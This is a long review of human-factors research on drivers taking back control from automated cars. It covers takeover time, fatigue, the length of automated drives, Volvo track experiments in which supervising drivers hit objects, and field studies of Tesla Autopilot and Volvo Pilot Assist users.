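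Crashes are the outcome that matters most, but small experiments measure them poorly. If none of 15 drivers crashes, the true crash rate could still be as high as 18 per cent (the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval). Researchers therefore look at how close drivers came to crashing, usually with

time to collision = distance to the obstacle / closing speed.

Time to collision is the time left before two vehicles collide if both keep their current speeds. It changes throughout the manoeuvre, and researchers keep the lowest value.

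Suppose two drivers at 120 km/h get a request 7 seconds before they would hit a wreck, and both start braking after 3 seconds, when the wreck is 133 metres away. A driver who brakes at a constant rate a and stops g metres short is still g + v²/2a metres from the wreck when his speed is v. His time to collision at that moment is g/v + v/2a, and the lowest value this reaches is

√(2g / a).

The first driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops 64 metres short, so his time to collision never falls below 4.0 seconds. The second brakes at 4.5 metres per second squared and stops 10 metres short, and his time to collision falls to 2.1 seconds. The first did better on time to collision and the second on peak acceleration. Neither measure accounts for traffic behind the car, and the first driver's stop might have caused a crash if a lorry was following closely.

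The standard deviation of lane position is informative only while the driver means to stay in lane, because a driver who sensibly moves out of a blocked lane shifts 3.5 metres sideways. Steering corrections are ambiguous even when the driver means to stay in lane, because he may make many of them when he is alert or when he is struggling.

Researchers also define the same measure in different ways. Cao and colleagues found ten different end points for takeover time. Takeover time ended when the steering wheel had turned by 0.25 degrees in one study and by 10 degrees in another. Brake pedal thresholds ranged from 0.036 to 10 per cent of the pedal's travel. With the lowest thresholds, a twitch as the driver grips the wheel could count as the start of the manoeuvre. "Reaction time" meant the time until the hands reached the wheel in one paper and the time until the manoeuvre began in another.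 Cao and colleagues found similar differences in how researchers calculate time to collision, steering reversals and lane position, so two studies that report the same quantity may have measured different things.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) pooled 51 experiments from 48 articles, covering both the timing and quality of takeovers. Non-driving tasks made takeovers worse, particularly tasks that placed the same demands on the driver as driving. The evidence that shorter time budgets impair takeovers was weak, much as in the BMW experiment. Displays that gave the driver extra information during the takeover had no effect overall. The overlays that Stanton and colleagues tested did help drivers choose between braking and changing lanes, but a measure such as peak acceleration may not reflect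 whether they chose well.

### The first minute back at the wheel

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied how 37 experienced drivers drove in the first minute after the automation switched off on a simulated motorway. In one drive it switched off after every six minutes of automated driving, and in another whenever the driver had looked away from the road ahead for 10 seconds. Each time, the driver steered for a minute before the automation resumed. The analysis covers the first handover of each drive, when the driver had no obstacle to avoid and only had to keep the car in its lane at around 70 mph.

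For about 10 seconds after taking over, the drivers made few steering corrections and the car kept a steady path. The corrections then rose sharply and the car began to wander, and both measures settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues interpret the first 10 seconds as a lag before drivers really resumed control. The automation had left the car in the middle of its lane on a gently curving road, so it presumably took a while to drift far enough to need correcting.

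After the regular handovers, the drivers looked steadily at the centre of the road. Drivers whose automation had switched off because they were looking away took 15 to 20 seconds to concentrate on the road ahead, and their gaze then spread out again until about 40 seconds had passed.

Merat and colleagues suggest that drivers need around 40 seconds to regain adequate and stable control, several times the 7 seconds that many experiments allow. At 120 km/h, a car covers 1.3 km in 40 seconds. But these drivers were unhurried and on a clear road, so the result does not show that they would have failed to avoid a wreck after 10 seconds. The study also had no fully manual drive for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 40 seconds people need whenever they start steering a simulator.

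Their other conclusion, that drivers regain control better when they expect the handover, is less secure. Cars wandered less on average after a regular handover (0.27 metres against 0.51), but the difference was not statistically significant. Drivers also made significantly more steering corrections after regular handovers. Merat and colleagues interpret this as better control, although they note that researchers normally associate more corrections with a demanding task. By design, drivers had just been looking away when an irregular handover occurred, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of expecting a handover from the effect of looking away.

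A more recent analysis, *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024), found a much shorter settling time. In data from two simulator experiments, drivers' speed and side-to-side movement stabilised within 8 to 10 seconds. Heart rate and skin conductance, which rise with stress and effort, took longer to settle. The difference between 10 and 40 seconds may well come from different measures and definitions of "stable". Even 10 seconds is about three times the average takeover time, so many drivers would not yet have settled if a second hazard appeared soon after the request.

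### Traffic in the next lane

An empty road makes a takeover much easier. The traffic-density experiment by Körber and colleagues, which showed that drivers take longer to respond in traffic, also recorded how they drove after taking over. Its 72 participants, half of them in their twenties or younger and half around 67, each took over three times at 120 km/h. Each time, a stationary vehicle suddenly appeared 233 metres, or 7 seconds, ahead. The neighbouring lanes were empty or had a car every 100 or 50 metres.

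| Mean result | No traffic | 10 vehicles per km | 20 vehicles per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deliberate input | 2.6 s | 3.4 s | 3.5 s |
| Minimum time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.7 s | 1.6 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 2.9 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | 4.3 m/s² |
| Peak braking | 3.4 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² |

More than one in ten takeovers in traffic ended in a crash, significantly more than on the empty road. Traffic also shortened the time to collision by about 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, a very large effect (1.3 to 1.6 standard deviations). This was mostly because drivers began about 0.8 to 0.9 seconds later. They put their hands on the wheel just as quickly in every condition, so the delay arose while they were looking and deciding.

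Doubling the traffic from 10 to 20 vehicles per kilometre made no significant difference to any measure. Perhaps the main difficulty is checking whether the lane is free, which drivers must do as soon as there are any cars at all. The experiment had no group driving by hand, so it cannot show how many of the crashes were due to automation. Many people driving by hand would also have trouble with an obstacle that appears 7 seconds ahead in traffic.

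Half the participants played Twenty Questions with the experimenter during the drive, to simulate a phone call. This narrowed the range of their eye movements but did not significantly change their takeover times. One player, aged 79, missed the request while the experimenter was answering a question, and had not responded 5 seconds later. The researchers left this person out of the takeover statistics.

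### Whether drivers know how well they did

Drivers who can tell when a takeover has gone badly might learn to put the phone down sooner. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, compared what predicts drivers' ratings of their own takeovers with what predicts the car's movements. In a simulator, 57 drivers each took over nine times, with 7 seconds to avoid a collision ahead. The traffic varied, as did the difficulty of the memory tasks they were doing. After each takeover, the drivers rated how satisfied they were, how worried they had been about an accident, and how much more or less time they would have liked. The analysis covers 466 takeovers.

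The researchers first used a machine-learning model to predict each outcome from the driver's characteristics, such as age, experience and driving style. They then added measures of spare capacity (how capable the driver felt minus how demanding the takeover seemed) and some eye-tracking data, and checked how much the prediction error fell.

| Outcome | Fall in prediction error when spare capacity is added |
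|---|---|
| Satisfaction with own performance | 37% |
| Worry about an accident | 26% |
| Peak acceleration | 14% |
| Peak deceleration | 13% |
| Largest steering angle | 10% |
| Time the driver would have liked | 4% (not significant) |
| Minimum time to collision | 3% (not significant) |

The first two figures partly reflect the fact that drivers rated their capability and their satisfaction in the same questionnaire. The last row is more informative, and it shows that drivers' sense of how well they could cope hardly helped to predict how close they came to a collision. Satisfied drivers may therefore have had no larger a safety margin than dissatisfied ones. But drivers who felt less capable did brake and steer more abruptly.

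Satisfied drivers also spent less time looking in their mirrors, were more willing to take risks and rated their own takeover skills highly. This sounds like overconfidence, although Liang and colleagues found that drivers who looked in the side mirrors for longer steered, accelerated and braked harder. Traffic density, which the model did not include, could easily explain both behaviours, because a driver surrounded by cars has more to check and is likely to drive less smoothly, however careful they are. For the same reason, a count of mirror checks is a poor measure of takeover quality when traffic differs between trials.

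### After an hour of automation

In the experiments so far, drivers had been out of the loop for between 30 seconds and about 15 minutes. Several research groups have tested whether longer automated drives make takeovers worse, and their results conflict.

Bourrelly, Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues (2019), in *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance*, found that drivers reacted more slowly, swerved more sharply and were drowsier after an hour-long automated drive than after a 10-minute one. Thirty people sat in a moving-base simulator and watched a film of their choice through three automated drives in a row, lasting 10 minutes, an hour and 10 minutes. Each drive ended with a takeover request.

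Two other simulator experiments found that the length of the automated drive had little or no effect on takeovers. In one, drivers doing a visual search task reacted more slowly after 20 minutes of automation than after 5, but peak accelerations and time to collision did not change significantly. In the other, 64 people took a drive of one or two hours and could use their own smartphones. The length of the drive made no difference to their takeovers.

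| Automated drives compared | What drivers did meanwhile | Takeovers after the longer drive |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 20 minutes | Visual search task | Somewhat slower, no worse in quality |
| 10 minutes and 1 hour | Watched a film | Slower, with sharper avoidance |
| 1 and 2 hours | Used their own phones | No difference |

These results are compatible if takeovers get worse between 20 minutes and an hour into the drive and then stay about the same. The first comparison would end before the decline, and the last would begin after it. Research on passive fatigue, the tiredness that comes from having too little to do, makes this pattern plausible. *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, for example, started from the hypothesis that this fatigue sets in after about 40 minutes of low workload. But the experiments also differ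 in what the drivers were doing, and someone absorbed in their own phone may stay more alert than someone watching a film.

The null results may also reflect small samples. If the 64 drivers in the longest experiment were split evenly between the two durations and two levels of automation, there were 16 in each group. A comparison of two groups of 16 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about

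2.8 × √(2 / 16) = 0.99 standard deviations.

The standard deviation of takeover time in the traffic-density experiment was 1.0 to 1.3 seconds, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a slowdown of half a second or more. Bourrelly and colleagues tested the same people after each duration, which removes differences between individuals from the comparison and makes a real effect easier to find.

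Practice cannot explain the slower takeover after the hour-long drive. That drive came second, and Zhang and colleagues found that people are usually about a second faster at their second takeover. Total time in the simulator does not seem to explain it either, because the third takeover was not the worst. The length of the unbroken stretch seems to matter more, and Bourrelly and colleagues conclude that several short automated periods are preferable to one long one. However, by the third takeover drivers had also had more practice, and the second takeover may have woken them up.

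A single experiment with many durations would be needed to settle how takeover performance changes with the length of the automated drive. A French experiment described by ONISR (2022), the national road safety observatory, divided 52 people between automated drives of 5, 15, 45 and 60 minutes. With about 13 people per duration, the groups are too small to compare crash rates, because even a difference between one crash and four could easily be chance. Each person went through the simulation twice, so the experiment tests the effect of practice better than the effect of duration. Some people took over better the second time, but there were as many collisions in the second run as in the first. Nobody crashed both times, so a few consistently poor drivers don't account for the collisions.

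### Tiredness and elapsed time

A driver who has been in the car for an hour may be tired, bored or less aware of the traffic. Researchers can begin to separate these effects by making some drivers tired before they set off.

UDV's *Tiredness and level 3*, a report by the accident research arm of the German insurance industry, describes an experiment of this kind with 60 people aged 18 to 87. Half had slept normally, for almost eight hours on average, and drove during the day. The other half had slept for just under five hours, avoided caffeine and drove between 8 p.m. and midnight. Half of each group had a Level 3 car and the rest drove by hand. Nobody had a phone or any other task to do.

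Trained observers watched each driver's face on camera and rated signs of tiredness such as yawning and long blinks. The sleep-deprived drivers got the takeover request once they were moderately tired, which could take as little as 15 minutes. The rested drivers got it after about an hour, however tired they were. The request came as heavy rain began. About 5 seconds later the car in front braked from 120 to 80 km/h, so the researchers could see how people coped with a hazard just after taking over.

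The table compares the results for tired drivers in automated cars with Kuehn and colleagues' results for alert but heavily distracted drivers in the first part of the same project.

| Time by which 90% had done it | Tired, no task | Alert, highly distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the road | 1 s | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 3–4 s | 6–7 s |
| Switch off the automation | 6–7 s | 7–8 s |
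| First glance at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s | 12–15 s |

UDV describes the two sets of results as comparable except for the first glance at the road. The tired drivers had nothing to put down and got their hands to the wheel about 3 seconds sooner than the other group. They were only about a second ahead when they switched off the automation, and no longer ahead by the first check of mirror and speed. Tiredness therefore seems to have slowed understanding and deciding more than physical actions. The slowest tenth of the tired drivers had not yet switched off the automation when the car in front began to brake, but they were not immediately at risk because the automation kept control until they did.

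Automation added to the effect of tiredness. The tired drivers in automated cars checked their surroundings up to 6 seconds later than people who faced the same situation while driving by hand. The manual drivers had also slept too little or driven for an hour, so tiredness alone does not explain the difference. The effects of too little sleep and a long drive are harder to compare, because the sleep-deprived drivers also drove later in the day and in simulated darkness. The experiment also provides little evidence about drivers who are asleep when the request comes, because the sleep-deprived drivers got theirs while only moderately tired.

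A non-driving task can help keep people awake. In a simulator experiment with 48 people, 27 per cent of those who had to oversee the automation showed signs of drowsiness, compared with 6 per cent of those who watched videos or read on a tablet. After a structured handover lasting five seconds, neither group drove noticeably worse. A tablet may therefore keep drivers alert enough to respond, even though it slows their hands. But drivers who watched a film for an hour in the experiment by Bourrelly and colleagues still became drowsier, so how absorbing the task is may matter more than whether drivers have one.

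Boredom and fatigue also seem to act on different timescales. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* used the brain's electrical responses to events to measure how much attention drivers were paying. When people only supervised the car, their attention was already lower within the first 5 minutes. Mental fatigue developed separately over a long drive, whether or not the car was automated. An experiment that compares 5 minutes with 20 would not detect the early drop in attention, because both groups would already have it.

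### Drivers who have to keep watching

Most of these experiments tested people who were allowed to stop watching the road. Level 2 drivers and safety drivers have to keep watching it, and the evidence suggests that a long drive is harder on them.

The experiment with one- and two-hour drives tested both partial automation, where drivers had to supervise the car, and high automation. With partial automation, drivers who were drowsier or found their phones more appealing took over worse, while those under a higher visual and mental workload took over better. With high automation, neither drowsiness nor involvement in a phone task made a difference. This may be because drivers with high automation had to work out the traffic situation from scratch anyway, while supervising drivers had been following the traffic unless they were drowsy or absorbed in their phones.

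People also feel sleepier after supervising a self-driving car than after driving by hand. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* reports three small studies, with 17, 19 and 19 people, who rated their sleepiness after each. On the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (very alert) to 9 (fighting sleep), supervision raised the average by 1.2 to 1.5 points, a moderate effect of 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations. Listening to music made no difference. In the first two studies, the averages after supervision were 6.9 and 6.6. Individual ratings varied by about 2 points either way, so many people were probably above 7, the level beyond which the risk of an accident rises steeply. The paper's title suggests that steering had been masking existing sleepiness. If so, a supervisor who arrives short of sleep will feel it sooner than a driver would.

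Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested supervision more directly by asking people to watch for hazards during 40 minutes of simulated automated driving. As the drive went on, people detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly. Mackworth found the same decline, known as the vigilance decrement, in his clock test, which was much less like driving. Hazards are rarer on real roads, which could make detection even worse.

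Making people look at the road only partly solves this. In the experiment by Merat and colleagues, the automation switched off when drivers looked away, and by the third time about half of them had learned to keep their head and eyes pointing forwards. But the loss of attention after 5 minutes of supervision was measured in brain responses, and a camera that tracks the eyes may not detect it.

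## Experiments in real cars on test tracks and roads

Simulator experiments don't show whether people take over the same way in a real car. Researchers can test this on closed tracks and public roads, usually without a finished automated car. Many use the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person drives while the participant believes the car is driving itself. In Volvo's version, the hidden driver sits in the middle of the back seat with a second steering wheel and set of pedals.

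### Drivers who saw the object and hit it

*Automation expectation mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who supervise a very reliable car will step in when it meets something it cannot detect. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the videos of 76 drivers from two of the earlier paper's experiments. Each driver had supervised a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes on a rural-road test track near Gothenburg. The car followed a robot-controlled lead car at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic.

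The researchers told the drivers to supervise continuously and intervene whenever necessary. They also gave examples of what the system could not handle, including objects in the lane. Sixteen drivers got these instructions in writing and 60 in a classroom. During the drive, a test leader in the back seat watched the driver's eyes on video and triggered a reminder after long or repeated glances away from the road. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. They got a visual reminder if they let go for more than 5 seconds, with a sound added after 10.

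At the end of the half hour, the car came over a crest and the driver could see a stationary object, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, in the lane about 11 seconds ahead. The lead car soon hid it again, then suddenly changed lanes when the test car was about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, from the object. The automation neither braked nor gave a warning. At 70 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 24 metres, so a driver who braked that hard within 1.9 seconds of the lane change would have stopped in time. Most drivers steered around the object instead.

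Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. None of the drivers who crashed braked, nearly half never steered, and about a third never put a hand on the wheel.

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Object was a car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
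| Object was a garbage bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

Afterwards, 95 per cent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them it might not. About three quarters said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to intervene. Most of those who avoided the object had been unsure what the car would do or had not expected it to act, according to Pipkorn's doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022).

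A carmaker can check whether a driver is supervising by measuring where the driver's eyes point and whether their hands are on the wheel. In this experiment, drivers could pass both checks and still hit an object straight ahead.

### Why they waited

Victor and colleagues called the problem an expectation mismatch, meaning that the drivers saw the object but waited because they expected the car to avoid it. The timing of their reactions supports this explanation. In the larger of the two experiments, half the drivers were visibly surprised at least about 7.5 seconds before they reached the object, yet the typical driver started steering only about 1.5 seconds before. The lead car hid the object for much of that interval, which explains some of the delay. But drivers with low trust started steering 1.9 seconds (37 metres) before the object, while those with high trust started 1.1 seconds (21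 metres) before it.

Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay through looming, the way an object expands in the driver's view as the car approaches. An object of width w at distance d, approached at speed v, expands at a rate of roughly

w × v / d² radians per second.

At 70 km/h, an object 1.8 metres wide expands in the driver's view at 0.6 degrees per second from 60 metres away and 2.2 degrees per second from 30 metres away. A person driving by hand would respond to a fairly small expansion, but one who expects the car to brake tolerates more before concluding that something is wrong. Getting from 60 metres to 30 takes 1.5 seconds, half the time these drivers had.

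A simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019) supports this account. They compared drivers using adaptive cruise control, which slows down for the car in front, with drivers using ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed. When the car in front braked and the adaptive system failed without warning, its users braked later than the other group. Both systems held the car's speed, so the delay probably came from what drivers expected the car to do.

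Expectation cannot be the whole explanation, because 25 of the 46 drivers with high trust avoided the object. They seem to have shown surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, although this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Drivers' behaviour over the previous half hour may also matter. Tivesten and colleagues (2019) found that 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the drive. Drivers who stared at the centre of the road or responded slowly to reminders were also more likely to crash. Gaze measured over half an hour was therefore somewhat predictive of crashing, although gaze in the last two seconds was not.

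The drivers rated their trust after the conflict, so the link between trust and crashing is hard to interpret. Someone who has just hit a garbage bag has a reason to say he trusted the car to avoid it. Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) provide better evidence that trust causes crashes. They manipulated people's trust in an automated car and found more collisions among those with high trust.

Poor instructions are another possible cause, although the drivers had heard that the system might miss objects in the lane. Half an hour of smooth driving apparently influenced them more than the instructions did. Since every driver received some warning, the experiments cannot show how many would have crashed without one.

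The artificial setting may have encouraged drivers to wait. A test leader and a safety driver sat behind them, and the obstacles were soft. All the participants worked for Volvo Cars, though not on automated driving. They could reasonably have assumed that their employer would not let them hit anything dangerous, or that the researchers wanted to see what the car would do. On the other hand, a car owner may have had months of uneventful driving to build up trust, whereas the participants had 30 minutes. The 28 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often drivers would crash on the road. Even for this event on this track, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 19 to 39 per cent.

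### Hands on the wheel

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference. In the larger experiment, drivers under this rule started steering 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, and the others 1.6 seconds before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If drivers delay because they are waiting for the car to act, having their hands on the wheel saves little time.

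However, the groups were too small to rule out a benefit. The crash rates in the table are compatible with anything from a decrease of 17 percentage points under the rule to an increase of 25. Holding the wheel may also help more when the car itself steers wrongly, because a driver who feels the wheel turn may counter-steer by reflex. Llaneras and colleagues (2017) tested a silent failure in which the car drifted out of its lane. Drivers intervened more successfully when the system made them take hold of the wheel if they ignored reminders to look at the road. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a rule might work better if it made drivers apply some force to the wheel instead of just resting their hands on it.

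### The same hazard after a takeover request

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, repeated the test with the inflatable car but changed what the automation did. Thirty-three drivers used a car with simulated Level 3 automation and could read or use a phone or tablet for 30 minutes. They then got a takeover request either 9 or 18 seconds before the object, and had to press two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds to take over. Another 15 drivers steered themselves, with only adaptive cruise control. Nobody in either group crashed.

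| Automation | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Car steers, driver supervises, no request (2018 experiment) | 30 | 8 |
| Adaptive cruise control, driver steers | 15 | 0 |
| Level 3, request 9 s before the object | 17 | 0 |
| Level 3, request 18 s before the object | 16 | 0 |

If supervising drivers and Level 3 drivers were equally likely to crash, a split as uneven as 8 of 30 against 0 of 33 would occur in fewer than two of every thousand experiments. Drivers free to read a magazine did better than drivers told to watch the road, because they knew from the request that avoiding the object was now their job. The result for adaptive cruise control suggests that people who still have to steer also understand that avoiding the object is their job, although 15 drivers is a small group. These results don't show that takeovers are safe in general, because with no crashes among 33 drivers, the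 true crash rate could still be as high as 9 per cent.

The drivers took about as long to switch off the automation with 18 seconds available as with 9. In simulators, people usually take longer when they have more time. But in this experiment every driver saw the same 6-second countdown on the instrument panel, so the drivers with 18 seconds could not know they had more time. They used the extra time after taking over, and began braking earlier, even before the lead car moved aside.

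In both Level 3 groups, the request came at least 6 seconds before the lead car revealed the object. In the BMW simulator experiment, the request and the wreck appeared together, so drivers had to find the wheel and pedals while the danger was in view, which people driving by hand did not have to do. Pipkorn argues that some of the poor driving that researchers attribute to automation may be due to this lost time.

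A car on the road can give such an early request only if it has information about the hazard before the driver can see it. Pipkorn's simulated system was assumed to have this information, even for objects that its radar could not yet detect. That is realistic for planned roadworks, but for a vehicle that has just broken down and is hidden behind a lorry, the car would need a warning from another vehicle or the road operator.

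In a related track experiment on roadworks, *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), 17 people steered through a narrow path of traffic cones after driving by hand, after 4.5 minutes of automation and after 14 minutes of automation. They played a game on a tablet during the automated driving, and the takeover request came 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone.

| Mean result | By hand | After 4.5 min | After 14 min |
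|---|---|---|---|
| Time to switch off the automation | – | 2.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Time to the first cone when steering began | 3.0 s | 3.4 s | 3.2 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.3 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| Peak forward acceleration | 0.9 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² |

Nobody hit a cone, and drivers started steering slightly earlier after automation than when they had driven manually throughout. They also drove about 1 metre per second faster, perhaps because the car slowed while they looked for the accelerator and they then hurried to catch up with the lead car.

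After the longer drive, four of the 17 drivers failed to switch off the automation at their first attempt because they let go of the buttons too soon. Nobody failed after the shorter drive. These four account for most of the difference in takeover time, so the longer drive seems to have made people forget the procedure more than it made them tired. All of them had practised at a standstill and on a training lap. A car owner who seldom gets a takeover request could easily make the same mistake.

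### Routine requests on public roads

Researchers cannot stage a hazard on public roads, so they study non-urgent takeover requests there. Pipkorn had 30 people ride in a Wizard-of-Oz car for an hour. Each person got four requests, each after 5 to 6 minutes of automation, and could do what they liked during the automated stretches. The European projects L3Pilot and Hi-Drive funded Pipkorn's thesis work.

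In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues report that every driver switched off the automation within 10 seconds of a takeover request. Drivers who were looking at a phone or another task when the request came were slower at every step than those looking at the road. Where drivers were looking affected their response more than how many requests they had already had.

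Where drivers looked was a bigger concern than how quickly they responded. In 72 per cent of cases, they first looked at the instrument panel, where the request was displayed. In about 5 per cent, they switched off the automation without having looked at the road. Drivers took 15 seconds to start watching the road as much as they did when driving manually. A driver may therefore take over promptly but have barely seen the car's surroundings. A different display might reduce the problem, since this one drew drivers' eyes down to the panel.

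Drivers also resumed control safely in two other road experiments, one on German motorways (Naujoks and colleagues, 2019) and one in congested traffic in San Francisco (Rydström and colleagues, 2022). The San Francisco drivers took considerably longer. Pipkorn thinks this is because they had no previous experience or training, unlike the drivers in the other two experiments. Buyers of a Level 3 car may also lack experience and training when they get their first takeover request.

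For *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put eight Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners, in a simulated Level 3 car in real traffic jams in November 2024. The assessors were allowed to look away from the road, but they generally stayed attentive and looked for reasons to intervene early. They were experts on a short drive, and the researchers had asked them to describe aloud what they saw and did, which would itself keep most people watching. Even so, their behaviour suggests that first-time users in an experiment may be more alert than owners who have grown used to the system.

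### How far simulators and real cars agree

Experiments in real cars and in simulators both show that supervising drivers respond late when the car gives no warning. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving under daytime*, for example, people supervising with their hands off the wheel began to avoid hazards later than people driving manually, and came closer to a collision. Both kinds of experiment also show that non-driving tasks slow takeovers and that practice speeds them up.

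The simulator and track experiments differ most on how badly people drive after a request. In the BMW simulator, peak accelerations after automation were two to three times those of people driving by hand. On the track, they were only 15 to 40 per cent higher. But the simulated car was travelling at 120 km/h and the track car at 70, and stopping from 120 takes almost three times the distance. The BMW drivers also had less time and no practice with the hazard, whereas the track drivers had already driven through the cones twice. The lack of real motion in many simulators may well contribute to harsh braking and steering, but these experiments cannot show how much.

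Takeover times are equally hard to compare between simulators and real cars. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a road experiment in which drivers responded faster than in simulators. Liang and colleagues compare an average of 1.14 seconds in developers' reports of real takeovers with 2.72 seconds in the mostly simulated studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled. But the developers' reports cover test drivers whose job is to watch the road, so the difference is weak evidence of how simulators affect ordinary drivers' takeover times. To settle the question, an experiment would have to give similar drivers the same request, task and hazard in a simulator and in a real car.

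Experiments in real cars are also limited, mostly because researchers must not injure anyone. On the track they use soft obstacles, moderate speeds and little or no traffic, with a second driver ready to step in. They cannot let an exhausted driver approach a wreck at 120 km/h with a lorry alongside. In Pipkorn's Level 3 experiments, the automation also kept working until the driver switched it off, so the results do not show what happens when it fails without warning while the driver is reading. Everyday use could eventually provide some of this evidence, but Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that some manufacturers have recently paused their Level 3 systems, citing high costs, weak demand and the narrow conditions in which the systems work.

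## How ordinary drivers supervise automation, from field data and crash investigations

The drivers on Volvo's test track had half an hour to get used to a car that steered itself. Owners have months or years, with nobody sitting behind them watching their eyes. Researchers have learned about owners mostly from cameras in ordinary cars and from crash investigations, and nearly all of this evidence concerns Level 2 systems.

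### Cameras in ordinary cars

The most reassuring results come from Tesla drivers. Fridman and colleagues (2019), in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, recorded people who used Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, for 34.8 per cent of their miles. The researchers examined 18,928 disengagements and found 8,729 "tricky situations", where something on the road could have led to a crash. Several annotators reviewed each one until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they judged that the driver had done so in every case. The researchers called this functional vigilance. Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary on the news site Slashdot, reports that in about nine cases out of ten the driver had acted before the problem developed.

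Drivers who missed nothing in the study could still miss rare situations. Rei gives the total distance as 323,384 miles, so the drivers covered about 112,500 miles with Autopilot on. If an event never happens in n miles, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95 per cent confidence), or one missed situation every 37,500 miles here. At that upper limit, drivers would miss almost 27,000 situations in a billion miles on Autopilot, and a minority of those misses would cause harm.

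The sample also favours attentive drivers because it consists of disengagements. A driver who overlooked a hazard that the car then handled by itself would not appear in it. Edward Niedermeyer, in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, objected that the researchers had recruited owners partly through Tesla forums, whose members may have wanted the system to look safe, and that the data contained no crashes. Niedermeyer acknowledged that he had clashed with Fridman before, but some of his points came from the paper itself. Fridman and colleagues had suggested that drivers stayed alert partly because Autopilot made mistakes often enough to remind them of its limits. If so, their vigilance could fade as the system improves.

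*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando and colleagues, 2021) analysed drivers' glances around 290 occasions when they switched Autopilot off on a motorway without any emergency. With Autopilot on, drivers' glances away from the road were longer, and fewer of them were related to driving. The most common off-road glances were down or at the centre screen and unrelated to driving, and 22 per cent of these lasted more than 2 seconds.

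*Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a related study of 16 Tesla owners, found that this change happened as soon as drivers engaged Autopilot. They looked down more and took their hands off the wheel more. They seem to have decided that they could do something else once the car was steering, whereas vigilance experiments would predict a gradual decline in attention over the first half hour.

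### Four weeks with a new car

In a trial by Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, ten volunteers new to Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. At first they were about as attentive with the system as when driving by hand, but later they became more likely to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. Drivers were more than twice as likely to show such signs of disengagement after a month, Reagan said in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers.

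The volunteers were no less attentive with adaptive cruise control alone than when driving by hand. Similarly, on Volvo's test track, none of the 15 drivers who still had to steer hit the inflatable car.

The trial continued with two more groups. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) compared all three in *Rinse and repeat*, using video from motorways and similar roads. The first group (A) is the ten drivers from the 2021 paper. The table gives the share of time drivers spent on tasks needing their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

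| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B started out more careful with Pilot Assist than without it and ended up less careful. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Group C's drivers used the automation far more, and their cars had newer software with more insistent warnings to hold the wheel. The researchers had also stressed the system's benefits when training them, but had stressed its limits when training the other groups. The trial cannot show which of these differences mattered.

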